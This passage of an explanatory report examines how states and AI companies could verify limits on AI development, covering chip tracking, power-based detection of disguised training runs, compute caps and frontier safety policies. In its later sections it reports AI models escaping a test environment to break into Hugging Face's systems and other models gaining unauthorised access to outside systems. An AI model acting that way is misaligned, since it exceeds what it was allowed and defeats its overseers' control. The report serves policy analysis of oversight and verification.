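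Governments have so far discussed much more modest measures. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to keep talking and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The system would depend largely on each government reporting its own incidents.

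### What an outsider could observe

A large training run occupies thousands of chips, so inspectors could start by counting chips. In the simplest scheme that Scher and Thiergart describe, each country declares its AI data centres and the chips in them. Inspectors check a random sample and use cameras to make sure no chips leave. This scheme needs no new technology. New chips are fairly easy to track because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. The millions of chips that companies had bought by 2024 are harder to trace because nobody kept a central register.

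Missing chips could end up in a secret data centre. Scher and Thiergart doubt that monitors could reliably find one, because the world has tens of thousands of data centres and a country could spread a training run over several small sites. *How to Catch a GPU* relies on a single analysis, which shows that monitors could detect a site as powerful as about 10,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, but does not establish the smallest site they could find. If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, a site with 10,000 H100s would reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 29 days and 10<sup>26</sup> in about 290.

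If a treaty requires countries to declare every AI data centre, finding an undeclared one would give inspectors clear evidence of a breach, whatever its chips were doing. Compliance at declared sites is harder to judge, because the same chips can train a model or run one for customers (inference).

Training and inference draw power differently. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power supply cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current in five-second samples while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of workload. A program trained on the recordings could tell training, inference and other computing apart with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Training was easiest to recognise when the chip updated the model's weights, which caused a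 brief dip in power.

Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed the training by 28 to 69 percent. They tested the program on each disguise after training it on the other three. It detected at least 99 percent of the training hidden by three of the disguises and 48 to 88 percent of the training hidden by the fourth, which rose to at least 98 percent once they added a rule for detecting the dip. These results are better than Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024, when they thought power readings would probably be a poor guide to what a determined state was doing. But a state could put far more effort into a disguise than two researchers did, and all the recordings came from a single chip.

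Chips also report their own power use and temperature, so a monitor could work without the extra sensor. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used these readings to detect disguised training. Their accuracy averaged 98 percent across twenty kinds of disguise but was only 43 percent on the hardest. The larger problem is that the operator controls the software that collects the readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) warns that an operator can reset, forge or suppress the counters on current commercial chips.

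An operator can also log what every chip did. A verifier re-runs a sample of the logged jobs, checks that the results match, and adds up the unexplained chip time. If a data centre with 100,000 chips can account for 95 percent of a year's work, the other 5 percent could still supply about 6.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The verifier could then confirm that the operator stayed within a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but not one of 10<sup>25</sup>. The re-runs also have to take place in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster, which would give verifiers raw evidence to compare with the log.

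Inspectors might avoid judging the work by restricting what the chips can do. Scher and Thiergart see promise in dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips and allowing only a slow connection between each group and the outside. A slow connection is enough to send text to customers, but training a large model across many groups needs a fast one, so inspectors would have to check the connections rather than the code.

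### Chips that vouch for themselves

Some engineers want to build verification into the hardware. For example, a chip can show roughly where it is by replying to servers at known locations. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip whose reply arrives within a hundredth of a second is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make a different device answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart think that existing chips probably could not keep their keys safe from the most capable states, and that more secure chips would take at least two years to develop.

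In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine what American officials, exporters and auditors could do within about a year to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. They think the same methods could help monitor an international agreement.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses a more ambitious design, in which a second processor would sit beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant case and produce reports of the chip's activity that others could verify. Because each country would worry that a rival had hidden a weakness in the design, two rival blocs could each supply a processor, and the device would lock if their outputs differed.

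Inspectors would also have to catch sabotage in the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining one finished device in every thousand. If the examination always exposes a compromised device, inspectors have a 63 percent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. The same calculation gives a 99 percent chance for a batch of 5,000 but only 10 percent for a batch of 100. Sampling works much better for a limit on training than for a ban on copying models, because a large illegal training run would need many compromised chips, whereas smuggling a powerful model out of the system might need only one.

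The table below rates how well each kind of evidence would support an accusation.

| Evidence | Readiness | Support for a finding of breach |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared data centre | Inspections possible now; small sites may escape notice | Strong if the treaty requires declaration, weak on what the chips did |
| Inspector's own power sensor | Tested on one chip | Moderate, enough to justify a closer look |
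| Readings from the operator's software | Available now | Weak if the operator might cheat |
| Logs with re-run jobs | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | Strong if a job does not match its log, weak if some hours are merely unexplained |
| Signed statements from secure hardware | Years away | Strong while the keys stay secret |

Under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, examine how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. For example, "We develop AI responsibly" could become "no run at these sites exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP this year". The researchers group the methods,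 some more mature than others, into those based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They think that finding arrangements both countries would accept needs further research and testing.

### Capability and intent

Compute use leaves physical traces during a training run, whereas a capability test requires a model to test. Scher and Thiergart identify three further difficulties with capability tests: the verifier has to be sure it is testing the right model, the test must not leak either side's secrets, and it has to measure what it is supposed to measure.

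Secure hardware could help with the first two difficulties, for example by confirming that the company deploys the same model that was tested, but it can't fix a bad test. NIST, the American standards agency, advises evaluators on how to stop models from exploiting loopholes in test tasks. It also suggests sharing records of what the model did, but recognises that commercial secrecy may prevent this. Two governments could therefore see the same score and disagree about whether the model got it by exploiting loopholes, or whether a different test would have revealed more.

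Sensors can't measure intent, so a verifier would need documents, interviews or whistleblowers to enforce a rule against training a model for use in cyberattacks. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblowers to be useful for checking many kinds of claims. A whistleblower can tell inspectors where to look, but a government with only one person's testimony will struggle to persuade others to impose sanctions.

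Threats that depend on a rival's AI capability are also weaker when that capability is hard to observe. Under one deterrence proposal, the United States and China would each sabotage any attempt by the other to dominate through AI. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* objects that each country would have to observe the other's progress well enough to know when to act. Counting chips would not reveal progress that came from better algorithms.

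### When most alarms are false

Even a fairly accurate monitor can be wrong about most of the runs it flags. Suppose developers carry out 100 training runs under an agreement, and 2 of them break the rule. A monitor catches 90 percent of the breaches and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other runs. On average, the results look like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Breaches** | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
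| **Legal runs** | 4.9 | 93.1 | 98 |
| **All runs** | 6.7 | 93.3 | 100 |

Only 1.8 of the 6.7 alarms, or about 27 percent, are real.

If the parties promise to end the agreement after any alarm, they will probably end it over a legal run, because the chance of at least one false alarm passes 50 percent by the fourteenth run even if nobody cheats. If they promise instead to respond only when a breach is more likely than not, a single alarm will never be enough to trigger a response, and a developer considering cheating can work that out.

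As compliance improves, a larger share of alarms are false, so an agreement that nearly everyone keeps will produce mostly false alarms unless the monitor is very accurate. If 20 of the 100 runs broke the rule, 82 percent of the alarms would be real. If only 2 did, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 1 percent for two-thirds of the alarms to be real.

Each of two governments with separate monitors would also be unsure whether the other's monitor had raised an alarm. If the monitors' errors are independent, a government whose monitor raises an alarm should estimate only a 28 percent chance that the other's has too. A joint public ruling would remove that doubt, but both governments could still punish an innocent developer.

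A second check greatly reduces false alarms. Suppose inspectors apply a different test, with the same error rates, to every run that the monitor flags. About 87 percent of the runs that fail both tests are real breaches, but 19 percent of breaches escape instead of 10 percent. The second test has to be independent of the first, because an unusual but legal job that triggers both would still look like a breach.

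*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, recommends testing a monitoring system in advance to find out what usually causes its false alarms. It also recommends that the parties agree on a series of increasingly revealing investigations, ending in a finding of either technical error or malice. The essay cites the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence. Under this procedure, an alarm would trigger an investigation, and the parties would promise a penalty only for a confirmed breach, which is a promise they could realistically keep.

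However, if an alarm comes on day 60 of a 104-day training run and the investigation takes two months, the developer will finish training the model before the investigation ends. Daley argues that detecting a run after the developer has trained and copied the model provides information but comes too late to serve as a warning. He wants monitoring during training, a quick way to challenge a suspicious run, and mild first penalties such as closer inspection.

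### Access that reassures also exposes

Letting inspectors see more is the surest way to reduce false alarms, but it also shows them more that has nothing to do with the agreement. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Daley applies to AI, use this problem to explain why arms control is so rare. A state needs to see enough of its rival's activity to judge whether the rival is complying, but the same access may reveal weaknesses that the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. A deal is possible only if some level of access is enough to reassure one side and safe for the other to allow. Sometimes no such level exists, even if both sides would prefer to limit the weapon.

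The problem is smaller for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare ballistic missiles in fixed silos with biological weapons. Silos are large, immobile and easy to identify. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological agent, and the factory around it may contain many trade secrets.

Daley places AI data centres between the two. A cluster of thousands of chips is a physical installation that others can observe, but the same cluster might serve commercial customers, permitted research and military programmes. An inspector who checks whether a training run stayed under a limit could also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and how a leading laboratory organises its work.

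In Daley's view, AI causes these problems to make each other worse. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, so its rival is less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand stricter verification, as opponents of a nuclear test ban did with seismic readings. Stricter verification requires more access, which increases the fear of spying. AI can speed up this cycle because the tools that detect a forbidden run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking data. A government also has to consider what a future AI system might infer from records it hands over today.

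Daley's argument is plausible, but no government has operated a monitoring system of this kind, so nobody can yet measure how strong the cycle would be. Better technology also doesn't always require more access. The slow connections that Scher and Thiergart describe would show inspectors less of the work while making them more confident that no large training run was under way.

Cryptography may offer another way to verify an AI limit. An article in Lawfare describes techniques that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is correct, without revealing the data. The idea also has support in China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article published by Tsinghua University, Dong argues that modern cryptography can prove to outsiders that something happened without disclosing a model's weights or data.

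These techniques work best for claims about what happened. A proof that a declared data centre ran only permitted jobs does not show that the country has no other data centres. Daley accepts that cryptography can limit what an exchange reveals, and he wants the inspected party to be able to check what inspectors collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six narrow tasks, but have not shown that their methods would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state. Governments would still have to decide how much remaining doubt to accept.

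### A limit built around what auditors can measure

In late 2026 many people in Washington and San Francisco wanted to "pace" AI development, meaning to control its speed without stopping it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained that nobody knew what this would involve. The same week, Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed a definite limit, under which a company could use no more than 15 percent of its compute to make AI more capable. An auditor with access to the company's records could measure that share.

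Each company would log every job that its chips run, along with details such as who started it and which data it used. AI tools and staff would then decide whether each job contributed to research on capabilities. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. One of Larsen and Dean's examples shows how a company might change the way it divides its compute:

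| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research on capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The example is less strict than the proposed cap. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent AI from taking over, and would use the time to negotiate something more durable. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

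Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, explains why limiting only training runs might achieve less than hoped. Researchers would keep improving their methods during a delay, and those improvements could produce a sudden jump once training resumed, or rivals could steal them. A cap on research compute would slow the improvements too. Lifland also argues that nearly every other plan for slowing AI needs audited disclosure, because a company could evade almost any rule by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Auditors must therefore check both that the visible chips do what the company reports and that there are no hidden ones.

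Larsen and Dean think the basic version of their audit would not be robust enough under pressure, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. The effect on the 15 percent cap depends on whether they mean 6 percent of all the company's compute or 6 percent of the reported figure. In the first case, a company that reports 15 percent might be using anything from 9 to 21 percent, so an auditor could be confident of compliance only if the company reported 9 percent or less, and of a breach only if it reported more than 21 percent. In the second case, the range is only about 14 to 16 percent. Even the wider range is much narrower than the factor-of-two errors that can affect outsiders' estimates of training compute. Rivals would also all receive the same audited figure, so they would not have to guess at each other's estimates.

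The cap does worse on discreteness and salience, because it is a point on a continuous scale and nothing singles out 15 percent. Lifland uses 10 percent as an example. In the LessWrong post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) wants companies to devote 25 percent of their compute to safety, a figure based on the share of nuclear plants' capital costs that goes to safety. An earlier plan, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, included a temporary pause on improving the most advanced models. One way to enforce the pause would be to make companies spend all their compute on inference. That limit is much more obvious than 15 percent but would be far more demanding for companies.

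An auditor can also count a job's chip hours exactly and still not know which category the job belongs in. Larsen and Dean acknowledge that "capabilities" is hard to define and that many safety projects also make models more useful. They count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, which settles some cases but may discourage useful safety research. Staff may also come to classify borderline work generously without meaning to deceive. Executives might lie, employees might hide work from executives, and some relevant computing might take place outside the company. Larsen and Dean want companies to report the figures where false statements are punished, such as in financial disclosures, so that directors have a reason to check the figures themselves.

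A share can also stay constant while the amount grows. If a company cuts capabilities research from 64 percent of its compute to 15 percent, the researchers lose about three-quarters of their compute. If the company then quadruples its stock of chips, 15 percent of the new total equals 60 percent of the old one, and the researchers have almost as much compute as before.

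## AI companies' safety policies in practice

Caps on research compute are still proposals. Leading AI companies have set their own limits in their frontier safety policies, and nearly all of these limits depend on what a model can do. Each company interprets its own policy and can revise it, and its rivals have to judge from outside whether the company is following it.

### One danger, three triggers

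Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) all address the danger that AI systems could take over AI research and speed it up until people can no longer check the results.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | AI could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or automation brings "double the rate of progress" | A "superhuman research-scientist agent", or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | AI has sped up development, with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
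| **Promised response** | Log and analyse all critical development work, test models for dangerous goals, pursue ambitious security research, publish a risk report | "Halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards | Tighter security for model weights, and a risk review before public release or high-risk internal use |
| **Who decides** | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated employee | An internal Safety Advisory Group, subject to the company's leaders | "The appropriate governance function" |
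| **If rivals go ahead** | Does not promise to meet the stricter standards it recommends for the whole industry | May lower its safeguards if it says so publicly and stays more protective than the rival | May accept weaker security if it matches that of similar models elsewhere |

Anthropic counts progress as doubled when one year brings as much as two years would have. If extra computing power and better methods normally improve models by a combined factor of 9 a year, doubled progress would improve them by a factor of 81 a year. Automation must also plausibly have caused much of the increase. In July 2026 Anthropic added that steady progress would not count, even if progress without AI's help would have been much slower. To check the trigger, a rival would need to know Anthropic's past and present rates of progress and the reason for the difference.

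The three companies would also react at different points. If automation made AI progress three times as fast as in 2024, that would probably pass Anthropic's trigger but fall short of OpenAI's fivefold figure. Google DeepMind would have to decide whether the change was substantial. However, all three policies also mention the full automation of AI research, although they define it differently. This is roughly what Schelling would expect, since full automation stands out in a way that no particular multiple does.

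The next table rates the three triggers by the features of a usable line.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Discreteness** | Low for faster progress, higher for full replacement of staff | Low for faster progress, higher for a superhuman researcher | Low |
| **Salience** | Low for a doubling, moderate for full replacement | Low for a factor of five, moderate for full automation | Low |
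| **Precision** | Moderate, since the cause of a speed-up is a judgment | Moderate, since "generational" improvement is a judgment | Low |
| **Verifiability** | Poor, though outsiders review some risk reports | Poor | Poor |
| **Completeness** | Moderate, since development can continue | Fairly high, since the response covers development itself | Moderate, since the risk review does not apply to further development |

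The promised responses are often less exact than the triggers. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but does not say how small the remaining risk must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, objects that without a stated level of assurance the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

Outsiders also know little about the people who make the decisions. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes parts of the company's latest revision but finds its new governance section thin. At OpenAI, even the existence of the team that assesses catastrophic risks was disputed. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that it remained.

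### The case for leaving room for judgment

The companies argue that fixed triggers would often be wrong, and Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, provides an example. It required the company's next tier of safeguards for any model able to survive and copy itself without human help. A year later, Anthropic concluded that this ability, at the level it had defined, did not call for those safeguards, and made it a reason for further testing instead.

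Anthropic also dropped a rule to test models every three months, because the schedule led staff to prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones. It dropped another rule, which required a sixfold safety margin between current models and a dangerous level of ability, because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the margin should be.

Google DeepMind says that its assessments will often be partly subjective because the science of AI risk is still developing. OpenAI treats the result of any single test as a lower limit on what a model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of the model.

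These are good reasons not to tie a policy to one test for years. A poor test can miss a real danger or cause a needless pause, and after a few mistakes nobody would take the trigger seriously. But uncertainty about tests does not mean the developer should be the one to interpret them. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, a rule can leave some cases open if a neutral body has recognised authority to settle them. Anthropic largely accepts this. It acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good risk assessment, and recommends that third parties eventually judge whether each developer's safety argument is adequate.

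### Acting on doubt

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These included filters to block help with weapons, and they made the model's weights harder to steal. Anthropic's policy called for these safeguards once a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for earlier models. It could not rule it out for Opus 4, so it applied the safeguards without having established that the model could give such help.

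Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that few employees would be able to steal one. Even if that is right, the company made its standard easier to meet just before it had to meet it.

Adding safeguards when a danger cannot be ruled out is cautious, and OpenAI later did the same with its own models. But it makes a trigger less informative to others, because a rival that sees the new safeguards cannot tell whether the developer found a danger or only failed to rule one out. Companies may also be less willing to act on such doubt when the response is expensive.

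In February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work of one of its entry-level researchers. The model had already reached the top of the scale on most of the automated tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It asked them whether three months of work on tools around the model would probably make it a drop-in replacement for such a researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

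The company then questioned the five who had given the more worrying answers. It reported that they had either been thinking of an easier threshold or become more doubtful on reflection, and it put the final count at zero out of 16. Those five may well have misunderstood the question, but some of the other eleven could have too, and Anthropic does not appear to have asked them. Outsiders could reasonably have reached different verdicts depending on whether they trusted the first answers or the revised ones.

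### What became of the promise to pause

Later that month, Anthropic removed both the entry-level threshold and its promise to pause. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund trace how the promise had changed since 2023.

| Policy | Promise | When Anthropic could go ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pause if safeguards for the next level are not ready | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
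| October 2024 | The same | A rival has passed a danger threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards |
| February 2026 | Delay only in certain situations that depend on rivals | In all other situations |

Anthropic's explanation closely resembles the pause-or-race game. If one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. It also argues that the old policy discouraged honesty, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced the company to stop work.

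Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favourably. They think Anthropic was unlikely to have paused, and that an openly weaker policy is better than a strong one the company would not follow. They also see drawbacks. A pause would have credibly signalled that the company took the danger seriously, and might have pushed governments to act. Other developers modelled their policies on Anthropic's and may now weaken them.

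Many people thought the old promise was unconditional, although a footnote contained the exception for rivals. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them. Besides damaging Anthropic's reputation, such a misunderstanding can mislead other developers. A rival that held back because it believed Anthropic would stop would have been relying on an understanding that Anthropic did not share.

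In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might consider pausing even where its specific commitments did not require it. It now says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. This leaves the option open, but rivals cannot tell from it whether Anthropic would pause.

Anthropic's current policy is most exact about procedure. The company promises a risk report every three to six months and will share the full version with at least 200 employees. It also plans to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its main procedures. A rival can notice a missing report much more easily than a wrong judgment about automated research. But a company could publish every report on time, conclude in each one that the risk was high, and continue anyway. For this case, the policy requires the board and an independent trust to approve a report that relies heavily on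 the argument that rivals pose the same risk.

Even a clear rule is harder to rely on when it changes often. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and changed its definition of automated research in three of them. Most of the changes after February were small, and some gave outsiders more power. Still, a developer that wanted to match Anthropic's commitments would have had to check for changes every few weeks.

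### One table, two readings

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it was the company's first model to hit "high" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI was more guarded in the model's safety report, saying that it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level but was treating the model as if it had, and was "activating the associated safeguards".

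OpenAI's framework lists four measures for models at this level. One is safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The framework requires these safeguards before "large-scale internal deployment", when many of the company's staff and systems use the model.

The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without them. OpenAI replied that it needed them only when high cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safety report had clarified its intent, according to Fortune (2026).

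The disagreement comes from the layout of a table, which has separate columns for each ability, the risks it creates and the required safeguards. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the risks column, where OpenAI explains how a model with both abilities might escape the company's controls. The safeguards column contains no such condition.

Read on its own, the safeguards column supports the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI's reading is still possible because the safeguard seems meant for a risk that arises only when a model has both abilities. A later passage is also ambiguous. It calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has High ability in any tracked area, but it appears in a row about long-range autonomy, so it could apply only to models that also have that ability.

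If OpenAI's reading is right, the safeguard depends on a second judgment that is even harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI groups long-range autonomy with abilities that either need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously or cause no direct harm by themselves. One more sentence in 2025 could have prevented the dispute.

The wording also has legal consequences. California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and forbids misleading statements about compliance, so the Midas Project alleged a breach of state law in its complaint. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document explaining how its practices fit Californian and European rules, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as their foundation (OpenAI, 2026). A court or regulator could eventually settle publicly what the disputed sentence means, which the company and its critics cannot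 do by arguing.

The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* presents the case as part of a wider pattern, in which companies seem to set aside commitments that conflict with releasing a model. The group looks for violations, so its collection of cases can't show how often companies keep their commitments under pressure.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts again questioned whether the company had properly put its misalignment safeguards in place. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered all internal training and testing in which models used tools. It later said that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented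 the break-in. These statements suggest that the gap was in internal use, which the disputed safeguard was meant to cover, though they do not prove that OpenAI breached its framework.

### A model at the highest level

OpenAI's framework has a level above High, called Critical. A model reaches it in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also qualifies if, given a general goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets. OpenAI promises to halt development of such a model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

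On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. After the Hugging Face incident, it had already paused some training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, restarting it on 28 August.

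Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that the model did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* accompanied the launch of GPT-6 Astra, the company's first model at that level.

OpenAI therefore slowed down and devoted more computing power to safety. It estimated that its new monitoring alone used about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. But the promise to halt development never clearly came into force. In early August the company had not ruled out Critical ability, but had not confirmed it either, and some work on Astra continued under the new controls. By the time it confirmed that ability, it considered the safeguards ready. The promise could be read strictly, as requiring all development to stop on 7 August, or leniently, as not yet triggered.

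OpenAI also had to interpret the evidence for its decision. Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, and it broke into a well-protected browser and an operating system. OpenAI judged this enough to meet a threshold defined in terms of "many" systems. Another company with the same results might have waited for more tests, or declared the threshold crossed sooner.

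OpenAI's framework also doesn't specify how low an attacker's chance of success must be once all the safeguards are counted. In OpenAI's test of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for its predecessor. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten different tricks would have about a 59 percent chance of getting past the model at least once, though other filters and monitors might still stop the attack.

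While OpenAI was pausing work, Anthropic argued in a 186-page report that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after staff accidentally left them connected to the internet. Both companies may have been right about their own systems, but a government could not tell from the two announcements which developer was being more careful, and OpenAI's pause gave Anthropic no reason under its own policy to pause too.

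OpenAI was by then rewriting its framework, as it had said in 2025 it expected to do before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the document dated from 2023, when its highest thresholds were still hypothetical. In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* organised the company's safeguards by stage, from research to internal use and then public release. OpenAI has good reasons to learn from a model like Astra, but a company that rewrites a threshold just as its models reach it leaves rivals unsure which version to hold it to.

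### Two limits on military use

Anthropic and OpenAI came closer to adopting the same rule in February 2026, this time on military use. Anthropic had refused to let the American military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful purposes" and threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. During the dispute, Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that their company had the same limits. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* reports that employees of OpenAI and Google also signed a letter supporting Anthropic's stand.

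This looks much like a focal point. OpenAI could have chosen other military limits, such as bans on selecting nuclear targets or writing malicious software. It chose the two that everyone in the industry had been reading about, and each company could be sure the others had too. Both limits are short and restrict kinds of use rather than amounts. Altman added a third principle, that people should stay involved in high-stakes automated decisions, and wrote that OpenAI had "long believed" in all three.

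However, repeating a rival's words is easy. The test was whether each company would turn down military work that crossed the lines, and a company that accepted looser terms could win the business another had refused. Elon Musk's company xAI had already agreed to the Pentagon's terms. In the same memo, Altman said he still hoped to make a deal for the military's classified systems. The payoffs may therefore have been closer to a prisoner's dilemma than to a coordination game, and a focal point can't solve a single-round prisoner's dilemma.

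The two companies then differed in their contract wording. Altman proposed to allow any use "except those which are unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments", and gave domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons as examples of the exceptions. Anthropic's limits applied whether or not the law allowed the use.

If an agency lawfully bought the phone-location records of millions of Americans from commercial brokers and asked a model to trace their movements, it would probably break a rule against mass surveillance but not a rule against unlawful use. The government can also change what is lawful, since a president can amend some surveillance rules by executive order, without a vote in Congress.

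OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon soon afterwards and maintained that it protected the company's limits. Some outside readers concluded that the agreement allowed all lawful use and included the two limits mainly as examples. The companies had named the same two forbidden uses but had not agreed on who would define them.

Verification was no easier, because an AI company normally can't watch what the military does on classified systems. Pentagon officials objected to Anthropic partly because they feared it would question particular uses at critical moments. Anthropic denied that it would. OpenAI wanted researchers with security clearances to track how the military used its models. It also wanted to keep the models in data centres and out of devices such as drones. It is easier to check where a model runs than what it is used for. But a rule about location would be incomplete if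 a model in a data centre could choose targets and send them to a weapon over a network.

### How the policies score

Most of these policies grew out of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen AI companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four more joined later. The companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below that level. The last promise resembles the one Anthropic dropped in 2026.

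By Williams and Freund's count, twelve of the twenty signatory companies had published frameworks by March 2026. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares what the twelve frameworks contain.

| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Who is accountable for the policy | 12 of 12 |
| How the company will update it | 12 of 12 |
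| How often the company tests models | 9 of 12 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 of 12 |
| How testers draw out a model's full abilities | 7 of 12 |

In METR's comparison of 12 companies' safety policies, every company explained how it would change its policy, but only eight, including Anthropic, had conditions for halting development. Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI had none. The comparison records whether a policy includes an element, but not how good that element is.

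Stelling, Murray and colleagues applied a stricter standard in 2025, scoring the same twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can be deadly. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent. The elements most often missing included numerical limits on acceptable risk and clear thresholds for pausing development.

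The study graded documents, and a company can take precautions it has not written down, so low scores do not prove that the companies behave recklessly. Undisclosed precautions may make a company's models safer, but they give rivals no reason to hold back.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic no longer promises to pause alone, but its policy now contains three conditional promises. Two apply when the company has a "highly capable" model, meaning one that passes its threshold for automated AI research, and the third applies more generally.

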